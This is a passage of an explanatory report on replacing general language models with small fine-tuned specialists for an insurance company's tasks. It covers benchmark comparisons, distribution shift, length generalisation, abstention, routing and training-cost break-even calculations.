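The small models clearly outperformed large general models at relation extraction, which means finding how the people, places and things in a text are connected. For example, from "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw", a model should extract Warsaw as Curie's place of birth. In *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier*, Christou and Tsoumakas (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model with half a billion parameters on labelled examples. On general texts such as news and Wikipedia articles, its average F1 was 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5.4 averaged 0.69 on the same texts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.66.

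The general models had a short instruction and no examples, so they had to guess conventions that the small model had learnt from its training data. Christou and Tsoumakas make a similar point, and say that the result doesn't mean small models are inherently stronger. On literary texts, the gap was widest on a dataset that GPT-4o had labelled, where a fine-tuned model could also learn how GPT-4o tends to label. The gap was smaller on a dataset with human labels, where the fine-tuned model scored 0.92 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.83. A few well-chosen examples in the instructions would probably have helped the general models.

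Conventions also mattered in *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (2026). The task was to sort documents into 51 subcategories with fixed names, and GPT-5 sometimes invented its own. The fine-tuned model led the general models by 15 to 20 points on the main benchmark, but by only 7.4 on real data. Compared with prompting the base model, fine-tuning improved the choice of broad category by 8.7 points and the use of the correct subcategory names by 29.2. The insurance company could avoid some of the naming errors more cheaply, with software that accepts only the names on its list.

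Extracting fields from contracts is closer to the company's work on claim letters. In *A Few Good Clauses* (2026), a small model trained for legal documents reached an F1 of 0.842, 0.022 higher than the best general model. It led outright on only 5 of 26 fields, so the two were about equally good. A small model that matches a general one can still be the better choice for letters the company doesn't want to send to an outside provider.

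*Anxiety Detection on Social Media* (Huynh and Pham, 2026) fine-tuned an adapter for a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on about 10,000 Reddit posts. The adapted model detected anxiety with an F1 of 0.812, while Claude Sonnet 5 reached 0.846 without any training on the task. GPT-5.6 Luna was about level with the adapted model, at 0.806. An older type of model with only 110 million parameters, pretrained on text about mental health and then fine-tuned on more of the posts, reached 0.831, better than both Qwen and Luna.

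Each post's label came from the forum where it appeared, and 69.3 percent of the posts from the anxiety forum contained the word "anxiety" or a variant of it. When Huynh and Pham deleted the names of conditions from all posts, the small model's score fell by 25.4 points, more than that of any other model they tested this way. GPT-5.6 Luna's score fell by 8.6 points. The small model had apparently learned to rely on a keyword during fine-tuning, much as a specialist might learn to look for the word "total" in generated claim letters. This was one small study with one dataset, but it illustrates how a model can score well by relying on a shortcut.

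Most of the fine-tuned models in these comparisons learnt from real, labelled examples, but the company's proposal depends on generated ones, for which the evidence is weaker. In *Machine Learning Without Data*, Golebiowski, Gryka and colleagues started with 10 to 50 real examples per task and had a teacher model write about 10,000 more. Their models with 3 or 4 billion parameters matched or beat much larger teachers in 16 of 18 comparisons. Both exceptions involved sorting banking customers' questions, the task most like the insurance company's email sorting, and the larger shortfall was only three points. The researchers work for Distil Labs, which sells this service, and the teachers were open models weaker than the best general ones.

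Fine-tuning can also fail to help when the base model is already good at the task. *Augur* (2026) tested models on predicting the outcome of product and policy changes by choosing among five answers. The same fine-tuning raised a Llama model's accuracy from 16 to 60 percent and lowered a Qwen model's from 54 to 50. With only 50 test cases, the drop may be chance, but Qwen clearly didn't gain as Llama did. Likewise, in *Better as Generators Than Classifiers*, a small model fine-tuned on generated examples scored about 5 points below its teacher at judging sentiment in English and German, a task on which large models have been trained extensively.

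### What the general model still does

All of these methods still need a general model to build the specialists, even though it no longer handles each letter or email. In Program-as-Weights, GPT-5.2 generated the 10 million examples in advance, and a new task then needs only the two models with 4 billion parameters. With compile by training, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 generate new examples for every task. If the company reorganises its departments, it has to describe the email-sorting task again and have these models generate another 2,400 examples.

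If a task involves only forty letters a month, 2,400 examples are as many as five years of real letters, so the general model might do more work building the specialist than it would reading the letters itself.

Using the general model only to build the specialist has practical benefits. Deng and colleagues' service sends the task description to the teachers, but customers' letters stay on the company's computers. A provider can change or withdraw GPT-5.5 without affecting an adapter the company has already saved. Employees can also inspect a sample of the generated examples before anyone uses the specialist, and might notice, for example, that the teacher has confused two dates.

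The benefit for capability control is more limited. A customer's letter can't reach the general model, so an attacker can't use hidden instructions in it to exploit that model's abilities. But the company or its supplier still needs access to a powerful general model, which may have all the capabilities the company wanted to avoid. The small model also keeps what it learnt in pretraining.

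## Inputs the generator never produced

A specialist learns from inputs that its generator writes, but the company uses it on inputs that customers and suppliers write. Suppose the insurance company trains a specialist to read the date of issue on garages' repair invoices. Its script writes invoices of up to 20 lines. Nine tenths of them give the date in figures, such as 14/03/2026, and the rest spell out the month. Real invoices can differ from these in four ways:

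- Familiar inputs arrive in new proportions. For example, half of the garages may spell out the month. In the extreme case, garages use a layout that the script never produces, so its share rises from zero.
- Inputs are larger or longer. The invoice for a fleet of vans may run to 200 lines, each with its own repair date.
- The rule changes. The accountants may decide to record the date of the repair instead of the date of issue, or an American garage may write 03/04/2026 for 4 March when the script always meant 3 April.
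- Inputs do not belong to the task. A customer may upload a photograph of a dented door, which has no invoice date at all.

Researchers call a change in the inputs alone a covariate shift, and a change in the correct answers a concept shift. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) notes that after a concept shift, a model may have to relearn the task from new examples. More invoices from the old script would not help with American dates, because the answers stored with them follow the old rule.

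### How far the error can rise

If each input has the same correct answer in live use as in the generated data, the specialist's error rates on live and generated inputs can differ by at most the total variation distance between the two input distributions. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set of inputs. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 100 percent if no input can come from both. The limit holds because the inputs that the specialist gets wrong are one such set, and the probability of that set under each distribution is the error rate on that distribution.

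Suppose the specialist misreads 1 percent of generated invoices. Suppose also that 80 percent of live invoices follow the generator distribution exactly and 20 percent have layouts that the script never produces, so the distance is 20 percent. The familiar invoices contribute 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 percentage points of error. The live error therefore ranges from 0.8 percent, if the specialist reads every unfamiliar invoice correctly, to 20.8 percent, if it misreads them all. Testing it on more generated invoices would not narrow this range, because none of them has an unfamiliar layout.

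If the script produces every kind of invoice at least occasionally, the company can predict the error much more precisely than the general limit does. Suppose the specialist misreads 0.5 percent of dates written in figures and 5.5 percent of dates with the month spelled out. The script produces nine of the first kind for every one of the second, so the overall error is 1 percent. If half of the live invoices spell out the month, the error rises to 3 percent, which the company can calculate from the two error rates and the new proportions. The distance is now 40 percent, so the general limit would allow an error of up to 41 percent.

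Almost no real invoice matches word for word one that the script could write. If the company compares exact text, the distance is therefore close to 100 percent and the limit excludes nothing. The limit becomes useful only if the company groups invoices by features that affect the specialist, such as date format and layout, and estimates each group's share from a sample of live invoices.

When the correct answers change as well, the limit on the error needs another term. *Empirically Estimable Classification Bounds Based on a New Divergence Measure* (2014) shows that the new error is at most the sum of the old error, the difference between the correct answers in the two settings, and a distance between the input distributions. With American dates, the input distributions could be identical and the specialist could still misread every ambiguous date. *A survey on domain adaptation theory*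 (2020) points out that sometimes no model could do well in both settings, so training on the original data can't produce one that does. If nothing on the page reveals the country, no model can read 03/04/2026 correctly for both British and American garages. The company would have to supply the country as an extra input.

### New proportions, options and subjects

In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) measured several of these shifts on the same models. They fine-tuned Qwen models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters to choose among listed answers in four tasks: identifying news topics, judging the sentiment of film reviews, answering yes-or-no questions and answering school science questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over three training runs.

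| Test | 0.6 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| The four familiar tasks | 78.5 | 91.4 |
| News topics in very uneven proportions | 89.0 | 87.4 |
| Familiar tasks with a near-copy of an option added | 69.3 | 89.1 |
| Exam questions in many subjects | 46.5 | 71.3 |
| Financial news, 20 topics | 38.2 | 59.5 |
| Banking requests, 77 types | 19.2 | 56.3 |

The new proportions did little harm. The small model's score of 89.0 percent is higher than its average for the familiar tasks only because sorting news is easier than the other three. New subjects lowered scores far more, although part of the drop reflects harder questions, since choosing among 77 types of request is difficult even for a model trained on it.

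Adding a near-copy of an option hurt the small model much more than the larger one. Small networks can also depend on details a user would consider incidental. In an extreme case, the Tiny Recursive Model's score fell from 40 percent to zero when Roye-Azar and colleagues changed only the puzzle identifiers.

### Longer inputs

Length generalisation means learning from short inputs and then succeeding on longer ones. Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied it in *Extrapolation by Association* using small transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. They trained the networks from scratch to add numbers of up to 16 digits. The networks did well up to that length and failed beyond it.

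Cai and colleagues then trained networks on addition together with two related tasks, and only the related tasks used numbers of up to 32 digits. One task was to add each pair of digits without carrying, and the other was to mark where carries occur. Many of these networks could add numbers of up to about 32 digits, although they had never seen an addition problem that long. Networks whose extra task was simply to copy the first number still failed at longer additions, so practice on long inputs alone was not enough.

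The method was unreliable. Cai and colleagues trained each combination five times on the same data, with different random starting weights, and some of the networks did not generalise. Accuracy on the longer problems also rose and fell sharply during training. A company whose first network handled long inputs could not assume that the next one would, even if it used the same script.

*Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) reports that transformers seem unable to generalise to longer inputs on most algorithmic tasks. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) notes that success varies between problems for reasons that remain unclear. Generalising reliably to much longer inputs is still difficult even with careful tuning, according to *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026).

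Longer training can make a model worse at handling texts longer than those it was trained on. In *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization* (2026), transformers trained in the usual way did best on such texts after 12,000 to 28,000 steps, then deteriorated. The usual method includes weight decay, which keeps weights small. Without it, performance peaked at 44,000 steps and the score on a test of finding information in long texts was 55 percent higher, but by the end of training that score had fallen to almost half its maximum. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, reduced the problem substantially. If the company keeps training until the error on 20-line invoices stops falling, it may end up with a specialist that is worse at 200-line invoices than if it had stopped earlier.

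The simplest solution is to generate longer examples. Izzo, Nichani and Lee proved the first numerical limits on how long training inputs must be for some simple transformers (*Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, 2025). More complex tasks need richer training data. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn found that lengthening the training inputs can be exponentially more efficient than adding more short ones (*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, 2026). The company can't use these theoretical results to work out how many lines its invoices need. But its script can write a 200-line invoice almost as easily as a 20-line one, so length is probably the easiest of the four differences to deal with, provided someone checks how long real invoices get.

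### From generated worlds to real ones

A generator also has to produce enough different situations. Early evidence about how many are enough came from video games. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, introduced Procgen, a set of 16 simple games in which a program generates the levels. They trained networks on between 100 and 100,000 levels of each game and tested them on new levels. Networks trained on few levels did much better on those levels than on new ones. In some games, networks needed as many as 10,000 training levels to do equally well on both.

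In another test, Cobbe and colleagues trained networks on game levels that always came in the same order. The networks became competent at the first several levels, which looked like progress. But when the researchers randomized the order, they found that the networks had learnt almost nothing about how to play in general. A script that writes every claim letter from a single template carries a similar risk.

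Procgen's test levels came from the same program as its training levels, so it measured only whether a network had seen enough of that program's output. Moving from a simulation to the real world is harder because the simulation may leave things out or get them wrong. A robot trained in a simulator may encounter a floor more slippery than any the simulator produced.

*DocDjinn* (2026) describes a network trained only on generated pages to mark tables, pictures and formulas. On one real page, it failed to mark a table as a single table, probably because the generated tables varied too little in size and structure. More varied tables might correct this. On another real page, it labelled formulas as formulas, but the people who prepared the test had labelled them as pictures. More varied pages would not resolve this disagreement, because the labelling rules differ.

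Models trained on generated data can also work well on real data, as TabPFN does on real tables. Lyu and colleagues trained small agents with simulated customers and tools. The agents did well on tests with nearly 100 tools, including ones for airlines, shops and telephone companies, but these tests were also simulated. During training, the simulator recorded its replies so that it would answer identical requests consistently, whereas a real booking service may time out or change its answer.

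### Widening the generator

If the script leaves something out of the training data, the company can add it. Saeed and colleagues' small model scored about 20 percent on banking requests both before and after fine-tuning, because they deliberately left such data out of the fine-tuning set. They cite earlier work in which a same-sized model scored 54.9 percent after training that included examples of recognising what a request is for.

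A wider generator helps only if it varies the features that differ among real inputs. *Generating Synthetic Invoices via Layout-Preserving Content Replacement* (Bevin, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) describes a generator that replaces details such as names and amounts in a real invoice but keeps the exact layout and fonts. The results look realistic and come with correct answers, but they never include a new layout. *Invoice Information Extraction* (2025) notes that real layouts differ between suppliers and languages, so the company would need a source invoice from almost every garage.

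The programmer can get some idea of how the specialist will handle a new garage by keeping a few layouts out of training and testing the specialist on them. *Information Extraction from Electricity Invoices with General-Purpose Large Language Models* (2026) describes a collection of generated Spanish electricity bills in which three of the test layouts do not appear in the training set. But the programmer also designed the layouts kept out of training, and real garages may produce stranger ones.

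More variety may also require a larger network. The smallest network that Cobbe and colleagues tested almost completely failed to learn the games when it was trained on many different levels, while larger ones learned faster and did better on new levels. If the company greatly widens its script, it may lose some of the savings that made a small specialist attractive.

### Adding real inputs

Logged invoices include kinds the programmer didn't think of, but someone has to supply the correct answers. A few hundred examples are sometimes enough, as they were for the network that searched for Lyapunov functions.

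A log of 300 invoices will probably miss a layout that occurs once in 1,000. Logs also contain only past invoices, so they can't include any from a garage that starts sending them next month.

Training on new examples can make a model worse at its earlier tasks. Saeed and colleagues tried to prevent this while adding new kinds of data in several rounds. In each round, they trained the model on 300 labelled new examples mixed with stored examples from earlier rounds. They kept an update only if it did significantly better on separate new examples and lost no more than five percentage points on the old ones. They needed another 260 labelled examples per round for this check and for deciding when the model should decline to answer.

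After the last round, the 0.6-billion-parameter model averaged 70.5 percent accuracy across old and new data, higher than with five other methods in all three runs. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 0.4 to 1.4 points lower than with the other methods, which Saeed and colleagues attribute to the strict rule for accepting updates. In one round, they gave the models only more data of the familiar kind, to test whether the rule would reject a useless update. Their experiments suggest that mixing in old examples and adjusting how much the model could change produced most of the gain in accuracy, and that the rule mainly prevented pointless updates.

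### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

The company could instead let the specialist handle familiar invoices and use software to detect those it shouldn't. A common method uses the numbers that the network's inner layers compute for each input. If an input's numbers are far from those of every known example, the software treats it as unfamiliar.

Unfamiliar inputs are not necessarily the ones a model gets wrong. Saeed and colleagues tested how well an input's distance from the training data, on its own, predicted errors, using a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Distance scored 0.54 for the small model and 0.50 for the larger one. Some inputs were far from the training data but easy, while the models gave confident wrong answers to some exam questions that looked familiar. Combining distance with other warning signs made the predictions less reliable.

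Changes across many inputs are easier to notice. For example, software could count how many emails a specialist sends to each department and raise an alarm if the proportions change. Saeed and colleagues applied such a test to the latest 50 answers and set it to raise false alarms in at most 5 percent of simulated periods without a shift. It detected 95 to 99 percent of changes in proportions that other detectors missed. The test detected this kind of shift best, but such shifts had done almost no harm to accuracy in their experiments, less than any other kind.

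If garages send the same invoices as before and only the accountants' rule changes, neither kind of detector can register the change, because the specialist's inputs and answers stay the same. The company would find out only if the accountants reported the mistakes.

### Declining to answer

A specialist can abstain, or decline to answer, when an error seems likely. The company then needs a fallback for those inputs. It also has to choose a threshold for abstaining, since a strict one prevents more errors but leaves more invoices for someone else to read.

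Saeed and colleagues set thresholds with a statistical test on labelled examples held out from training. They tried thresholds from the strictest to the most permissive and stopped at the first that failed. A threshold passed if they could be 90 percent confident that fewer than 10 percent of the answers given would be wrong. This guarantee holds only if later inputs resemble the labelled examples, and they state that no guarantee is possible for unseen shifts in the inputs.

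The table compares two measures of risk. The first is the probability the model gave to its chosen answer. The second is a formula that also includes how close the second-best answer was and how many options there were, with weights learned from the model's past errors. Each row covers 27 tests, from three runs on each of nine kinds of shifted data.

| Model size | Measure of risk | Inputs answered (percent) | Answers wrong (percent) | Tests above the 10 percent limit |
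|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Model's probability | 43.4 | 16.0 | 15 |
| 0.6 billion | Learned formula | 37.9 | 6.4 | 5 |
| 4 billion | Model's probability | 55.5 | 7.7 | 5 |
| 4 billion | Learned formula | 55.8 | 4.8 | 3 |

The learned formula clearly helped the small model, but it still declined more than 60 percent of shifted inputs. When Saeed and colleagues set a stricter limit of 5 percent and chose the threshold using only familiar data, the small model declined everything. On banking requests and financial news, even the 5 percent of answers it was most confident about were wrong 30 to 60 percent of the time, so no threshold could have let it answer many of those inputs safely.

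Abstention also worked poorly when a question had no correct answer. Saeed and colleagues removed the correct option from familiar questions, so the models should have declined them all. With the learned formula, the small model declined 35.8 percent of them and the larger one 17.2 percent. A version with more warning signs raised the larger model's average to 41.3 percent, but the three runs ranged from 14 to 72 percent.

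The models did much better when "none of the above" was one of the options. In a test where half of the requests fitted none of the 15 listed types, the small model chose correctly 71.5 percent of the time and the larger one 86.2 percent. The questions were different, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that the company could easily improve its specialist. Its script could also produce delivery notes, letters and photographs, with "no invoice date" stored as the correct output for each. The specialist might still invent a date for a kind of document the script doesn't produce.

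### Do general models degrade less?

The best direct comparison uses Italian medical texts. In *Small LLMs for Medical NLP*, Ferrazzi, Franzin and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters on real, labelled texts and compared it with a prompted Qwen model with 32 billion. On new examples from the fine-tuning datasets, the small model averaged 63.9 points and the large one 54.7. On six datasets not used for fine-tuning, the small model scored 39.3 and the large one 61.7.

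Half of the new datasets consisted of medical exam questions, and the large model had already outscored the small fine-tuned model on familiar questions of that kind, 82.8 percent to 64.0. The large model also received four worked examples from each new dataset, while the fine-tuned model received none. The comparison therefore probably overstates how much worse the fine-tuned model is at handling new data.

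Fine-tuning had opposite effects on the two kinds of new data. On the three exam datasets, the small model's average fell from about 42 to 34 percent. On the other three, which involved finding terms such as diseases and symptoms in medical records, its average rose from about 25 to 45. If the large model did as well on the new exams as on the familiar ones, its average on the records would be about 41, slightly below the small model's. If it scored only 70 percent on the new exams, its average on the records would be about 53. The small model may therefore have kept its lead at finding terms in records, the kind of task it was trained on, but we can't tell from the overall averages.

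Broader training seems to help with some inputs that differ from the training data. Cai and colleagues took a 360-million-parameter language model, saved at different stages of its pretraining, and fine-tuned each saved version. The later versions were better at adding numbers longer than those in their fine-tuning data, although the pretrained model could hardly do this kind of addition before fine-tuning. This gives the company a reason to adapt a pretrained model even when a network trained from scratch does equally well on generated invoices.

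But pretraining does not remove the problem. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) compared models with 7 to 14 billion parameters trained on requests from different groups of people. In 88 percent of comparisons, models facing requests from an unfamiliar group or region gave worse answers than models trained on matching requests. They gave better answers in at most 2 percent. Requests from a different period made much less difference. Larger models did not avoid the loss. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025), two general models got every familiar problem right, but their accuracy fell sharply when the task, the number of steps or the format changed.

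These experiments didn't include any leading commercial models, which may cope better. General models have a clearer advantage when the rule changes, as they did with Davis and colleagues' hexagonal Sudokus. An employee can tell a general model that a garage is American, and it will probably read 03/04/2026 as 4 March. With the specialist, the company would need new training examples or, more simply, a line of code that swaps the day and month for that garage.

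## Covering the whole task set: routing, fallback and cost

Each specialist does one of the insurance company's twenty tasks, so a router has to send every letter, invoice and phone call to the right one, and inputs that fit none of them need a fallback. The router and the fallback both add errors and costs.

### How a request reaches a specialist

Often the company needs no router, because its software already sends the general model a separate instruction for each task. A programmer can replace the call that sends the duplicate-invoice instruction with a call to the duplicate-invoice specialist. The company needs a router only where several tasks share one channel, such as its general email inbox.

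A simple router compares each new email with past ones. It turns every email into a list of numbers, so that emails with similar content get similar lists, and finds the ten past emails whose lists are closest to the new one's. If eight of them were claims, it sends the new email to the claims specialist. If the ten are split among several tasks, or none is very close, it uses the fallback.

A cascade tries a cheap model first, then decides whether the task needs another model. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (Sharma and Mehta, 2025) outlines a cascade in which a small model answers in a fixed format and a program checks the result. The system accepts the answer if it passes the checks and the model's uncertainty is low enough. Otherwise, a second small model tries to repair it. After a set number of failed attempts, the request goes to a large general model. For risky actions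 such as payments, the paper recommends a second check by another model or approval by a person.

Such checks can catch a policy number with a missing digit, but not a letter's date entered as the accident date, because both are valid dates. Sharma and Mehta propose measuring the cost per successful task, which is the total cost divided by the number of outputs that have the right format and run without an error. An output with the wrong date would count as a success. The company would do better to check a sample of answers by hand, estimate how many are correct overall, and divide the total cost by that number.

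Deng and colleagues built a working system of this kind, an assistant that answers questions on four websites using 28 small specialists arranged as a tree. Each question passes through only a few of them. When a student asks what has changed about an assignment, the first specialists classify the question as needing a written answer, not just a link. One specialist drafts an answer from the course page. Meanwhile, an ordinary search program looks through the class forum, and another specialist answers from the most relevant post. A final specialist chooses one answer or combines them. Deng and colleagues don't report how often the whole assistant is right, and they advise anyone who needs guaranteed correctness to check the outputs or keep ordinary code in control.

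### How errors add up

If a router picks the right specialist for 98 percent of requests, and that specialist answers 97 percent of those correctly, about 95 percent of requests succeed (0.98 × 0.97 = 0.9506).

Some work takes several steps, each using the result of the one before. To settle a claim, the system might recognise the email as a claim, extract the facts, find the matching repair invoice, calculate the payout and draft a reply. If each step has a 0.9506 probability of success, errors are independent and nothing corrects them, the probability that all five steps succeed is 0.9506⁵, or about 78 percent.

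The router causes much of this loss. Without it, five steps that each succeed 97 percent of the time would all succeed 86 percent of the time. Since these steps always come in the same order, a programmer can write the order into the code so that only the first step needs routing.

Errors are rarely independent in practice. A badly scanned letter may cause trouble at every step, so that the failures fall on the same few claims. If the same 5 percent of claims fail at all five steps, 95 percent succeed. If no two failures fall on the same claim, about 75 percent succeed. The 77 percent expected from independent errors is therefore close to the worst case. If checks catch half of the errors at each step and a fallback corrects those, the success rate over five independent steps rises to about 88 percent.

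A general model's errors also accumulate over five steps, so the company should compare the specialists' success rate on whole claims with the general model's measured rate, not with 100 percent.

### What measured routers achieve

Most research on routers is about choosing among several general models. This is harder than sorting an inbox, because it may not be clear from the question alone which model will answer correctly.

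In *LLMRouterBench*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 13 leading models on ten sets of difficult questions and tested several routers on them. The best routers were up to 4 percent more accurate than GPT-5, the best single model, or matched its accuracy at up to 31.7 percent lower cost. Other routers did worse than using GPT-5 for everything. A commercial router from OpenRouter, which chooses from its own list of models, was 24.7 percent less accurate. *FrugalGPT*, a cascade from 2023, also did poorly at saving money without losing accuracy. Sharma and Mehta cite the same method as coming close to the best model at about 98 percent lower cost, so savings measured on one set of models and questions may not carry over to another.

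*RouterArena* (2025), an earlier comparison of 12 routers, found that the commercial ones tended to be more accurate but much more expensive. The routers generally underused cheap models that would have been good enough.

Better routing methods have brought little improvement. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 methods on five benchmarks and found that the top five differed by only 0.22 percentage points on average. A simple lookup of similar past questions did about as well as any other method. The best results were 10.6 to 29.4 points below those of a perfect router, which would always pick a model with a correct answer if there was one. Eight of the routers gained an average of 1.24 points with ten times as much training data, larger networks for reading the questions and further fine-tuning.

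More than half of the shortfall came from questions that few of the models answered correctly. On one benchmark, these made up 13 percent of the questions but 64 percent of the shortfall. Routers mostly learn which models are good overall, so they miss cases where only a usually weaker model is right. Lu and colleagues suggest giving the router the beginning of each model's answer as well as the question.

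These results are less discouraging for the insurance company than they look. In a separate test with 20 small models, Li and colleagues found that the best routers did about as well as simply using the highest-scoring model for each set of questions. Most of the benefit came from recognising the kind of question, which is all the company's router has to do. A router accuracy of 98 percent therefore seems achievable for an inbox with clearly distinct tasks, though none of these experiments measured it.

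### The case for small models in agents

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a series of actions, such as searching a database and then writing a report. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak et al., June 2025) argues that small models should handle most of an agent's calls to a language model. The paper defines a small model as one that runs on an ordinary consumer device fast enough to serve one user, which in 2025 generally meant fewer than 10 billion parameters.

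Belcak and colleagues argue that most of a general model's abilities go unused in an agent, because developers write long instructions that restrict the model to a few narrow jobs. The agent's code also needs answers in one exact format, and a small model fine-tuned on that format should make fewer formatting mistakes. The researchers estimate that running a model with 7 billion parameters costs 10 to 30 times less than running one with 70 to 175 billion. They cite several small models that matched larger ones, including one with 8 billion parameters that beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 at calling software tools. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 were already old by 2026, but small models have also improved since that comparison.

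They propose converting an existing agent in six steps:

1. Record the agent's calls to the general model, with the inputs, the outputs and any use of tools. Leave out direct conversations with users.
2. Collect 10,000 to 100,000 examples and remove personal or confidential information.
3. Group similar calls automatically to find recurring tasks.
4. Choose one or more small models for each task, considering ability, licence and memory.
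5. Fine-tune them on the recorded examples, usually with adapters. The small model can also learn to imitate the general model's outputs.
6. Retrain the small models and the router from time to time as new data come in.

This procedure uses real inputs, which avoids many of the problems with generated ones. But the general model wrote the recorded outputs, so the small models may learn its mistakes. The insurance company would also need a long time to collect enough examples of its rarer tasks. If a task comes up forty times a month, collecting 10,000 examples would take more than twenty years.

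One objection that Belcak and colleagues answer is that a large model understands language better and so will always beat a small model of the same generation, even on a narrow task. They reply that small models can use designs suited to their size, that developers can fine-tune them for the task, and that extra computation while answering is cheap on a small model. They add that agents break complex problems into simple parts, for which deep understanding matters less. The point about fine-tuning is the most convincing, since fine-tuned small models did beat general ones at extracting relations from text. Extra computation reduces the savings, though. If a small model costs a twentieth as much per answer but has to answer ten times and take a vote, it costs half as much as the large model. Breaking up a problem also adds steps at which errors can occur, and a large model may still have to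 do the breaking up.

Another objection is that large providers can run models more cheaply because they serve many customers at once and keep their chips busy. A company's own specialist model may sit idle for much of the day and still need staff to maintain it. Belcak and colleagues accept that this objection may be right in some cases, but they point to better scheduling software and falling set-up costs. Since then, however, the hourly price of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, on a one-year contract has risen from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. Providers of general models also pay for chips, but a company that leaves its chip idle gets less from each dollar.

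The last objection is that the industry has invested so heavily in large models that it may continue with them. Belcak and colleagues concede that this could happen, but they think the advantages of small models could still lead the industry to switch.

"Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI" also estimates how many calls small models could take over in three open-source agents: 60 percent in MetaGPT, which imitates a software company, 40 percent in Open Operator, which automates workflows, and 70 percent in Cradle, which operates a computer through its screen. These estimates are based on what each agent does, and were not tested by replacing any calls. Even if they are right, the total savings are smaller than a 10- to 30-fold difference in price per call suggests. If all calls cost the same and small models handle 60 percent of them at a twentieth of the price, the total falls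 to 0.4 + 0.6/20 = 43 percent of the original cost. The remaining calls are probably longer and harder than average, which would reduce the savings further.

### What training costs

Training a small network costs far less than training a general model. Jolicoeur-Martineau trained the Tiny Recursive Model for ARC puzzles in about three days on four H100 chips, or about 288 chip-hours. Training for Sudoku generally took her less than 36 hours on a single L40S, a slower and cheaper Nvidia chip, and training for mazes took less than 24 hours on four L40S chips.

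H100 rental prices vary by provider. Akash Network, a company that sells computing power, cites a median of $3.39 per hour across 53 providers in September 2026. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), which the consultancy has since updated, lists $5.97 per hour for prepaid capacity at Amazon. The table uses the median for the H100 and assumes $1 per hour for the L40S. The last column gives the most arithmetic operations the chips could have performed at Nvidia's rated speeds, which are about 10¹⁵ per second for the H100 and a little over a third of that for the L40S. Training usually reaches less than half the rated speed.

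| Task | Chip-hours | Rental cost (US dollars) | Operations, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC puzzles | 288 (H100) | 976 | 1 × 10²¹ |
| Mazes | under 96 (L40S) | under 96 | 1.3 × 10²⁰ |
| Sudoku | under 36 (L40S) | under 36 | 5 × 10¹⁹ |

At Amazon's price, training the ARC network would cost about $1,720. These figures each cover a single training run and exclude failed experiments and the researcher's time.

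By comparison, the research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train its 2023 model GPT-4. That is at least 20,000 times as many as for the ARC network. If a leading general model costs $300 million to develop, in line with the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it costs about 300,000 times as much as the ARC network's training run.

This ratio is misleading for a company deciding what to buy, because the general model already exists and all its customers share the training cost. If its developer spends $300 million and the model answers a trillion requests, training costs $0.0003 per request. If a company spends $976 on a puzzle network and uses it 10,000 times, training costs almost 10 cents per puzzle, more than 300 times as much. The ratio matters more to someone who would otherwise have to train a general model, such as a government that does not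 want to depend on foreign providers.

### When a specialist pays for itself

A buyer needs to know how many calls a specialist must handle before it becomes cheaper than the general model. Let F be the fixed cost of building it, g the cost of one call to the general model, and s the cost of one call to the specialist. Let f be the fallback share, the fraction of calls that the specialist passes to the general model.

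Without a specialist, q calls cost gq. With one, the company pays F once, s for every call and another g for each call that falls back, which makes F + sq + fgq. The two totals are equal when

q = F / ((1 − f)g − s)

The bottom of the fraction is the average saving per call. If it is zero or negative, the specialist never pays for itself.

Suppose F = $2,000, f = 0.1, g = $0.002 and s = $0.0001. The saving per call is 0.9 × 0.002 − 0.0001 = $0.0017, and the specialist breaks even after about 1.2 million calls. If the general model's price halves, the saving falls to $0.0008 and the break-even point rises to 2.5 million calls. A company that expects prices to fall should be cautious about building a specialist that needs years to pay for itself.

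If the fallback is an employee who needs three minutes for each letter and costs $30 an hour, each letter passed on costs $1.50. With the other figures unchanged, the specialist can save money only if it passes on fewer than about one letter in 800, assuming that the general model needs no human help.

A learned router also has to recover the cost of its training data. To find out which model suits which request, developers usually run every candidate model on many past requests. With 10,000 requests and five models, this takes 50,000 runs, which cost $100 at $0.002 each. If the router then saves $0.0005 per request, it recovers that $100 after 200,000 requests.

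Lai, Bian and colleagues (2026) found in *Routing Should Pay for Itself* that developers can skip many of these runs. One existing router reached 99 percent of its full accuracy with 30 percent of the runs, and another needed 60 percent. The paper's own method groups similar requests and tests only some models on each one, favouring models that have done well in the group so far or have few results. It used 33 to 41 percent of the runs and kept quality about the same or improved it. The fastest conventional router needed 1.9 to 9.5 times as many requests to break even. The insurance company may be able to avoid the expense altogether, because its router only has to recognise tasks, and old emails already show which department dealt with them.

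### The sum at 2026 prices

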